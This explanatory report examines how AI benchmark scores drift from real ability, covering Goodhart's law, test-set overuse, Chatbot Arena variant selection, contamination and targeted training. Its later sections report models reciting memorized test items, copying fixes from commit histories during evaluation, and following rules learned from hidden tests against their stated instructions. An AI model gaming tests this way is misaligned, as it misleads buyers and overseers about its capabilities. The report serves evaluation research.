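# How AI benchmarks lose their meaning when developers optimize for them

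## Why would a measure of AI progress fail once developers aim at it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks for language models look like exams, with a few hundred or a few thousand questions, an answer key, and a score equal to the percentage the model gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and people compile them into public rankings called leaderboards. Much of what outsiders believe about the pace of AI progress comes from these scores.

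Developers should keep the test set, the examples used to score a model, out of training because a model can memorize answers. A program that stored every training question with its answer would score 100% on those questions and do no better than guessing on new ones. If the test questions are held out of training and drawn at random from all questions of that kind, and the model doesn't depend on which ones were drawn, the score estimates the model's accuracy on all such questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the score on a 1,000-question test will usually be within a point or two of that figure. Competition makes it harder to keep the model independent of the test questions, because developers see their results and act on them.

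Even a perfect estimate of accuracy on exam questions is only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that people can't measure directly. Buyers and governments care about whether the model can do useful (or dangerous) work, but they see the score, so developers have good reason to raise it. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists market position, investment and the attention of regulators among the things that a high leaderboard place brings. The paper assumes this without measuring it, but it's hard to doubt.

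Economists ran into a similar problem in the 1970s, when governments tried to set policy using statistical relationships that had been reliable in past data.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas made the more careful argument in 1976, against using large statistical models of the economy to choose between policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, he pointed out that the equations in these models summarize how people decide what to buy, invest and produce, and that people decide partly on what they expect the government to do. When the policy changes, sensible people decide differently, so the equations change too. In statistical terms, the coefficients that economists estimated under the old policy won't stay the same under the new one (Ljungqvist, 2018, *Lucas Critique*).

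The standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Some economists read the curve as a menu, on which a government could buy permanently lower unemployment with permanently higher inflation. Lucas built a small model in which the curve shows up in the data and the menu doesn't exist. Each seller sees the price of her own product, and can't tell how much of a rise comes from demand for that product and how much is general inflation. She produces more only when prices rise faster than she expected. In simplified form:

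output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. A year of 4% inflation then lifts output 1% above normal, and an economist with decades of such data would find a stable slope. Now the government raises average inflation to 4% permanently. Sellers come to expect 4%, so the gap between actual and expected inflation closes and output falls back to normal, even though the old data were accurate. The slope can also change, because if the new policy makes inflation more erratic, sellers infer less from their own prices and b shrinks.

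These effects can be large. In another example, Lucas calculated that firms would change their investment plans about seven times as much for an investment tax credit they expected to end soon as for one they believed permanent (about 4.5 times with more realistic timing).

Lucas wrote that his conclusion is "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting but "fundamental" for comparing policies. Forecasters can keep refitting the models' equations as behavior drifts, and the equations will track the next few quarters quite well. But a policy change that people react to at once, such as Lucas's example of an explicitly temporary tax surcharge, would throw off even the next quarter's forecast.

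### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier by watching monetary policy go wrong. British authorities had adopted a new system of monetary management in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the experience as troublesome and at times unhappy. Other central banks were also starting to use the money supply to guide policy. There are several ways to measure money, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975, as Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the central bank had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse"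 once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

The wording most people know came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The oil shock of 1973–74 upset most economic relationships, so a breakdown alone would be weak evidence for Goodhart's claim. The comparison between targeted and untargeted counts is stronger evidence, since the oil shock hit both. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites a later study of several developed economies in which the targeted count again behaved differently from the rest. The original comparison has a flaw, though, because central banks had picked the counts with the best track records. Those records were partly luck, so the chosen counts'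 performance would tend to drop more than the others' even if nobody reacted to the policy.

Goodhart calls his remark a throwaway line and says that, unlike Lucas's critique, it had no deeper analysis behind it. Lucas explains that a relationship changes because people respond to the new policy, so an analyst who understands those people could, in principle, work out the new relationship. Goodhart predicts that the relationship will tend to collapse and offers no way to work out a new one, which is why Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, finds him the more pessimistic of the two. Goodhart also makes a point that Lucas leaves out, which is that an authority that has set a target wants to report success and may ignore it when people game the number. The manager of an AI team with a target score is in much the same position.

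### Four ways for a score and an ability to come apart

The term "Goodhart's law" now covers several kinds of failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the highest score also favors noise that happened to raise it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, tests each on 500 questions and announces the best score. If the noise is independent across versions, that score will be about 74%, even without cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, though a longer test makes it smaller.

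Extremal Goodhart occurs when scores move outside the range in which people first checked the measure. On a mathematics benchmark, a rise from 50% to 80% may well reflect better mathematics. But if 3% of the answer key is wrong, a flawless mathematician would score 97%, and a model that scores 99% is reproducing some of the key's mistakes.

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Among models that haven't been drilled on multiple-choice biology questions, those that answer them better may also be better at planning biology experiments, because both skills come from wide reading in biology. A developer who drills a model on the multiple-choice format raises its exam score but doesn't improve its experiment planning. The developer may be doing this in good faith, using the benchmark internally to decide which training data helps.

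Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party whose aims differ from those of the people relying on the measure. Buyers want a capable model, while the developer wants sales and knows which benchmark buyers read. The developer can cause any of the other failures on purpose, for instance by testing dozens of versions and publishing only the best result, or by letting the test questions into the training data (contamination).

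Adding questions to a benchmark reduces the effect of luck on a score but doesn't help when a developer has trained its model for the test's format, so that problem needs a different remedy.

### A toy model of a benchmark score

Goodhart came back to the subject almost fifty years later. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, study people who face a public scoring formula, such as one for consumer credit, and who can inflate the facts about themselves at a cost. The scorer sees the true value plus the manipulation. Each person inflates up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The same reasoning gives a toy model of a benchmark:

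score = ability + benchmark-specific effort + noise

Ability here is the score a model would get, luck aside, if nobody had prepared it for this particular benchmark. Effort is the number of points that such preparation adds. Preparation costs money, so effort stays near zero while developers gain nothing from a high score. Once customers and investors reward high scores, the developer chooses how much to prepare the model.

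In this invented example, each extra point earns the developer $14 million. Gaining E points through tricks costs $E² million, because the developer uses the cheapest tricks first. The next point then costs about $2E million, so the developer stops at E = 7, where that cost reaches $14 million. Ordinary research adds 3 points of ability a year.

| | Ability | Effort | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
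| Before the score earns anything | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| First year of rewards | 63 | 7 | 0 | 70 |
| Second year, same rewards | 66 | 7 | 0 | 73 |

In the first year of rewards, the score rises by 10 points and ability by 3. An observer who had learned from the earlier period to equate a point of score with a point of ability would overestimate the new model's ability by 7 points. Lucas's argument about sellers applies to developers in the same way.

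In the second year of rewards, the incentive hasn't changed, so effort stays at 7 and a 3-point gain in score once again reflects a 3-point gain in ability. *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique* (Marcellino and Salmon, 2002) makes a related objection to Lucas: if people had already allowed for a policy change, and the statistical model captures that, the change need not invalidate the model. In the toy model, scores mislead when rewards change or when developers differ in effort. A firm with an ability of 66 that makes no special effort will rank below a firm with an ability of 63 that adds 7 points.

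Hennessy and Goodhart show that a scorer who knows what manipulation costs can correct for it, in the simplest case by subtracting a constant (here, 7). But their scorer also starts from clean data and knows what people gain from a higher score. Outsiders rarely know any of this about an AI company. Without it, they can still predict next year's score by extrapolating the trend, much as Lucas's forecasters did, but they can't tell how much ability the score reflects.

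### When no question leaks

Effort in the toy model raises scores without improving ability. Truong and colleagues analyze a case in which every point reflects real ability, but the benchmark still misdirects developers.

They describe a game between an evaluator and a developer. Many tasks matter to society, some more than others, and the evaluator knows only part of them. The evaluator announces how it will score models, the developer builds whatever model will score best, and society gets that model's average performance over all the tasks, weighted by importance. Contamination plays no role, because the score on a task can stand for the model's true accuracy on that type of question, as if the test never ran out of fresh examples. The developer's best move is still to specialize in the announced tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published list can rule out a loss: whenever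 the list is incomplete, some combination of missing tasks and weights exists for which the developer's best choice falls short of the best model for society. (This is a result about what can happen. With a well-chosen list the loss might be slight.)

The proposed remedy is to keep the tasks secret. If the evaluator draws a task at random from a private list, the developer has to prepare for everything that might plausibly come up, which may include tasks the evaluator never thought of. Each round reveals more of the list, so the protection weakens unless the evaluator keeps finding and filling gaps in the list.

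Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation. They extracted eight underlying skills from the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and let the evaluator see only the 90 of 400 tasks that draw on four of those skills. When the evaluator published a list of its tasks, the developer's model stayed well below the social optimum, no matter how many of the 90 tasks the evaluator used. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, the model came close to the optimum if the developer knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks.

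The argument uses no data on real developers. It also depends on tasks competing with each other, which the simulation ensures by giving each model a fixed amount of skill, so that a gain on one task means a loss on another. Real training budgets have grown, and practice at one task often helps with others, so specialization may hurt performance on other tasks much less in reality than in the simulation.

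### Where the analogy is loose

The economic analogy is imperfect because a central bank has no use for a particular money count in itself, whereas people often do want models that can do what a benchmark tests. A developer that wants a better score in programming might pay engineers to write thousands of practice problems, and the model may become better at programming as a result. In the toy model, the 7 points of effort could have produced some of the 3-point gain in ability, which would then have been smaller without the reward. Lucas's sellers produce nothing extra in the long run, but for benchmarks the lasting gain could be anywhere from nothing to nearly the whole rise in score.

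A published number can still be right after people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts a result from the 1950s showing that if the outcome responds to a public forecast without sudden jumps, there is at least one forecast that comes true after everyone has responded to it.

The most direct way to measure how far a rewarded score has drifted from ability is to give the same models new questions of the same kind, which nobody had a reason to prepare for, and compare the results. Researchers did this for image benchmarks after years of competition and found less damage than Goodhart's law would suggest.

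## Does competing on the same test set for years inflate scores?

Researchers rarely use a test set only once. They train a model, check its score, change something and test again. They also copy methods that scored well for others on the same test. After a few years of this, the models depend on the test questions even if nobody has trained on them, and scores may rise for that reason alone. This is called adaptive overfitting. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model chosen this way can make substantially more errors on new data than on the test.

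### How bad it could get

Suppose people score k models on a test with n questions. If they picked all the models without looking at the test, the largest gap between a model's score and its true accuracy should be roughly √(ln k / n). If they chose each model after seeing earlier scores, the gap can reach about √(k / n), as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. For 10,000 questions and 1,000 models, ignoring constants, the gap is about 3 percentage points in the first case and up to about 32 in the second.

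The 3 points come from luck, as with the developer who announced the best of 20 versions, but a longer test reduces the effect. If 100 models each have a true accuracy of 80%, the top score on 10,000 questions will be only about 1 point too high (2.5 standard deviations of 0.4 points each).

Getting anywhere near 32 points takes a strategy. Imagine a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions and an entrant who knows nothing about the subject. She submits 1,000 sets of random answers, which all score close to 50%. She reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and then, for each question, takes a majority vote across all 1,000 sets. The vote will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any new one. She never saw a single correct answer, only scores. (Her gain is 10 points and not 32 because of the constants.)

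Nobody does research like this, but researchers often combine the models that did best on the test, which is similar. Based on theory alone, the damage could be anywhere from negligible to ruinous.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked one of the most heavily used benchmarks in the field. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, all tiny and in color, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Its creators had paid students to pick suitable pictures from a collection of 80 million, filed under search keywords. Most of the collection was still unused, so Recht and colleagues could select new pictures the same way.

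The researchers traced every CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword and selected new pictures from the same keywords in the same proportions. These proportions matter because they affect what kinds of pictures represent each class. For example, the most common keyword for "airplane" is "stealth bomber". One researcher took the role of the students who labeled the original pictures, following the same instructions, and another checked the choices. They removed near-duplicates of the original pictures and ran no models on the new set of about 2,000 pictures until it was finished.

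A year later, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) updated these results and repeated the experiment on ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of photographs. The researchers collected new photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, and from a similar period. Paid online workers saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The researchers chose ten new images per class, 10,000 in all, so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

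They then ran models from a decade of research on the new images. Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. When it was allowed five guesses per image, its accuracy fell by 6 points, or about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalization gap

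The adaptivity gap is the old score minus the model's true accuracy on images of the old kind, so it measures adaptive overfitting. The distribution gap arises if the new images are harder or easier than the old ones. The generalization gap comes from chance in which images ended up in the new test set. With 10,000 images, chance will rarely move a score by more than 1 point, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

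A single model's drop doesn't reveal how much is adaptivity and how much is distribution, but a comparison of many models helps. Later models generally came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test. If the tuning had inflated their scores, they should lose the most on new images, and a gain of 1 point on the old test should be worth less than 1 point on the new one. Recht and colleagues found nothing like that. The rankings barely changed, and straight lines fit the results well:

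CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On CIFAR-10, for example, as accuracy on the old test rises from 90% to 95%, accuracy on the new one rises from about 79% to 88%.

The slope on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence than it looks. When models all score close to 100%, a harder test widens the gaps between them, which pushes the slope above 1 whether or not anyone has overfitted. Errors grew proportionally more for the best model, whose error rate almost tripled (from 1.6% to 4.5%), than for a much simpler, older type of model, whose error rate nearly doubled (from 14.4% to 26.9%). The rankings are better evidence because they are the same whether one counts errors or correct answers. Some teams surely tuned on the test far more than others, so heavy overfitting would probably have scrambled the order.

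### Were the new images just harder?

Recht and colleagues also built two other ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, changing only the rule for selecting images. All the images had correct labels. The original test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
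| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

A seemingly minor choice in building the test thus moved accuracy by about 14 points. Accuracy fell for old and new models alike, including types that predate most of the tuning, and a different selection rule turns the drop into a gain. Despite this evidence, some textbooks still treat the whole drop as an adaptivity gap, citing it as proof that researchers had overfitted to the old test sets.

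Recht and colleagues concede that their results don't rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting. If tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the rankings and the slope would look the same.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) puts a rough limit on how large such a constant inflation could be. About ten workers had judged each image, which gives only a noisy estimate of its selection frequency. The Flickr pool contained many poor images, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs. So if a new image and an old one both have a measured frequency of 0.75, the new one's is more likely to be too high by chance (regressional Goodhart again). Matching images on measured frequency therefore fills the new test set with images that are harder than they seem.

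To check, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead. After they corrected for this difference, the average ImageNet drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 (± 1.5). Adaptive overfitting may explain some of the remaining drop, but so may other differences between the images. The corrected slope is 1.01 (± 0.09), so gains on the old images still carry over to the new ones at about one for one, but they no longer appear to grow.

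### Why was there so little damage?

One possible explanation comes from the Ladder, a competition rule that Blum and Hardt proposed in *The Ladder* (2015). The organizer announces a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far. The entrant with the random answers would gain almost nothing under this rule, because only about seven of her 1,000 submissions would set a new record, and she needs all 1,000 scores. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers unintentionally follow something like the Ladder when they build on the model that set the record and ignore the ones that fell short. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

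Another explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that the models are very similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. The best of 100 nearly identical models scores barely higher by luck than any of the others, so testing many similar models inflates scores less than testing many different ones.

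Even ignoring the similarity between models, the standard calculation shows that ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to score about 257,000 independently chosen models and still be 95% sure that every score is within 1 point of its true value. Allowing for similarity raises that number about fourfold. These figures don't cover models that people chose after seeing earlier scores. For those models, the guarantees are much weaker, and the benefit of similarity depends on further assumptions.

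Mania and colleagues think several explanations are true at once. One is that some benchmarks have many classes, which makes their scores harder to exploit. Recht and colleagues saw little in their own data to favor one explanation over another.

### Kaggle and SQuAD

Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, allows a cleaner test for constant inflation. The organizers split the test data in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but the private part decides the final ranking. If the split is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so consistently lower scores on the private part would indicate adaptive overfitting rather than a distribution gap.

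Blum and Hardt analyzed a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, in which the top 50 submissions scored slightly worse on the public part of the test set than on the private part. These were the top 50 by private score, which slightly biases the comparison in favor of the private part. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores across many Kaggle competitions, and Miller counts their results among the growing evidence against widespread adaptive overfitting.

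There are exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect the Higgs boson that drew almost 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also shows large gaps between public and private scores in some competitions. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that scores AI agents on past Kaggle contests, uses the private leaderboards for this reason.

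Miller extended the evidence to language with SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. He rebuilt the original process for collecting questions, made a new test set, and ran models from the SQuAD leaderboard on it. He found no adaptive overfitting, even though the benchmark had been heavily used for more than five years. But when he made test sets from other kinds of text, all the models did much worse, though their ranking often stayed the same. So SQuAD scores accurately measured how well the models answered questions about Wikipedia but overstated how well they would do on other kinds of text.

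### Chatbot Arena

Selection did more harm on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where a company could test many versions of a model in private and publish one score. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Bradley-Terry statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

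*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants at once. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and the paper grew out of their complaints about how the Arena had treated a Cohere model.

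To see how much private testing could raise a score, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Their simulation of the same effect is harder to use because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

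LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. In LMArena's simulation, the best of 50 identical variants gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain faded as new votes came in.

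I think LMArena is right about the size of the luck.

With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high, a little over two standard errors. New votes after release then average out this error.

Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of choosing among variants that really differ. A company with 27 variants can find the one that Arena voters like best, and later voters will like it too. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That holds only if the voters' favorite is also the best model for other purposes, and Meta's Llama 4 entry gives reason to doubt that it is. LMArena said the entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made that clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly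 released version as a separate entry.

Singh and colleagues also argue that big companies get more data from the Arena, which they can use for training. By their estimate, Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. They count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%. LMArena replied with a similar figure of 40.9%.

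"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment with three copies of a small model, trained on mixes containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. Each copy was tested on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users, with another AI model judging the answers. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were 66.5% without Arena data, 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. The chat answers may still have improved in ways that an exam doesn't measure.

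LMArena objected that ArenaHard involves no human votes and isn't the Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena rankings. But a correlation across existing models may not hold after training on Arena data, for the reason Lucas gave, so the experiment doesn't show how much a company would gain on the Arena itself.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy dated April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. A provider that wants a score before the full public release must confirm in writing that it will release the tested model. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by strictly limiting the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. Arena still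 lets providers test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and shares those results with them privately.

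## How much of a language model's score comes from training for the test?

Developers of image models mostly trained on the same fixed set of pictures, so the test pictures could affect a model only through the scores its developers saw. Language models lack this protection because each company chooses its own training data, usually keeps it private, and includes text from much of the public web, where benchmark questions often appear with their answers. Test questions can get into the training data by accident, and a company can also write or buy practice material for a benchmark it cares about.

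Targeted training gives a model practice on a benchmark's format or type of task but, unlike contamination, doesn't use the benchmark's own test items or answers. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, call contamination "benchleaking" and targeted training "benchmaxxing". On a question about a farmer who sells eggs, a contaminated model may reproduce the memorized answer, $18, without doing the arithmetic. A model that has practiced on 10,000 similar problems has to work the answer out, and it will do about as well on a new problem about apples. The practice has made it better at short word problems, though the improvement may not extend to other tasks.

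### Fresh questions and equal practice

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues reported an early check for contamination in GSM8K, a benchmark of school-mathematics word problems. They had people write new problems, GSM1k, that matched the originals in style and difficulty. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, while the scores of the frontier models of the time barely dropped. These results were more mixed than those Recht and colleagues had found when they did the same with images.

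A fresh copy of a benchmark can't detect targeted training, because practice on school word problems helps with old and new ones alike. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tested for it another way in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Newer models were beating older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers gave every model the same extra practice on the type of task in the benchmark, then tested them again. Most of the newer models' advantage disappeared. Apparently the older models had mainly lacked practice rather than ability, and a good part of the newer models' progress on these benchmarks came from preparing for the type of question asked.

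### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

SWE-bench tests programming with real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 problems, and scores on it became standard in model announcements. The projects, including the human fixes, are public, and many AI developers train models on them.

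OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that led the company to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most of the faulty problems had tests that required something missing from the problem description. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails.

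The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hardest for models, and comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If only those 82 were faulty and nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked that knowledge would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

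To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the solution, so a separate AI judge checked whether it had given away hints in the strongest cases. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced reference fixes or task text for some problems. Gemini produced details of both from a problem's ID alone. The audit shows that all three developers' models had been trained on some of the material, but not how many points they gained from it, and OpenAI published examples without a count of affected problems.

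OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The same probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its endorsement. AI agents supervised by a researcher had counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had counted 249.

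Top scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Because 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed all the others. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. To pass others, the model must have guessed an unstated requirement or already known it.

Some models also looked up the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because models had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Such copying is easier to prevent than contamination. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that the group deletes later commits and cuts off network access when it runs that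 benchmark.

Memorization is harder to remove. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to the small print in two launches. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's score on SWE-bench Pro with a note about "evidence of memorization", and Anthropic published its scores while disclosing that its screens had flagged some problems in both SWE-bench Verified and Pro.

### Models that recite the test

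The most direct evidence of contamination comes from Qin and colleagues, who tested four public base models. A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't yet been trained to be an assistant. Qin and colleagues gave each model a few solved examples and then a test question, as evaluators usually do, but turned off the settings that normally stop the model after its answer. A base model will then continue with more questions in the same style. It ordinarily invents these, but a contaminated model may reproduce real questions from the test.

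After solving problem 66 of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble". Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the output matched the full question, any answer options and the reference answer, ignoring capitalization and spacing. They excluded anything already in the prompt.

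They also calculated an adjusted score, called Anti-Hack, by counting every leaked item as wrong without changing the total number of items. The averages below cover 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
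| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it assumes that ERNIE would have failed every leaked item without seeing it beforehand, which is very unlikely.

On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.21 to 17.21, so 74 points came from the 80.1% of items that leaked and 17.21 from the 19.9% that didn't. ERNIE therefore solved about 92% of the leaked items (74 / 80.1) and about 86% of the others (17.21 / 19.9). The last two columns below are this report's calculations from Qin and colleagues' published figures.

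| Benchmark | ERNIE's score | Adjusted score | Correct on leaked items | Correct on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.21 | 17.21 | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 98.60 | 14.20 | 99% | 97% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 59.15 | 32.81 | 76% | 50% |

If ERNIE had done only as well on the leaked items as on the others, its score would have fallen by about 5 points on GSM8K, 1 on OpenBookQA and 9 on GPQA-Main, instead of by 74, 84 and 26. Leaks seem to have helped most on the hardest benchmark, where the model had more to gain. The other three models score between 48% and 51% on GPQA-Main, so ERNIE's lead there probably came from the leak. But across all 20 benchmarks, the same calculation gives ERNIE an average of about 84, still ahead of the others.

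That figure is probably too high, because ERNIE may also have seen items that it didn't recite. HumanEval+ shows how much the strict matching rule can miss. It uses the same 164 questions as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the questions, but its code matched the HumanEval+ solution for only 6.1% of them, so its adjusted score on HumanEval+ is still 78.66. If reciting the question alone counts as a leak, ERNIE's overall average falls to 60.93.

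The adjusted score gives ERNIE no credit for items detected as leaked, although it could have solved most of them anyway. Undetected leaks could in principle put its real ability below the adjusted score, but the withheld credit leaves a large margin for them. ERNIE's uncontaminated average probably lies between 68.55 and 85.17, and these data aren't enough to determine whether it deserves first place.

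### Altered tasks and hidden rules

Developers train assistants and coding agents further after the base model, often on automatically graded practice tasks. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which tests whether agents can cope with small changes to familiar tasks. They took 89 tasks from DeepSWE (the benchmark that replaced SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index), changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the tests to match. One change was to require lowercase filenames.

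When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to familiar tasks. They may be right, but as with the new ImageNet photographs, the altered tasks could simply be harder. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with 89 tasks. Testing programmers who had never seen either version would help measure any difference in difficulty.

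In a November 2026 report from R40 Research, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker studied Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, which its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the rule.

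Qin and colleagues found the same pattern in their own runs, using an AI judge to identify hidden rules. K3.1 Pro stated at least one hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks while working normally, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions and supplied the opening of the reasoning, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

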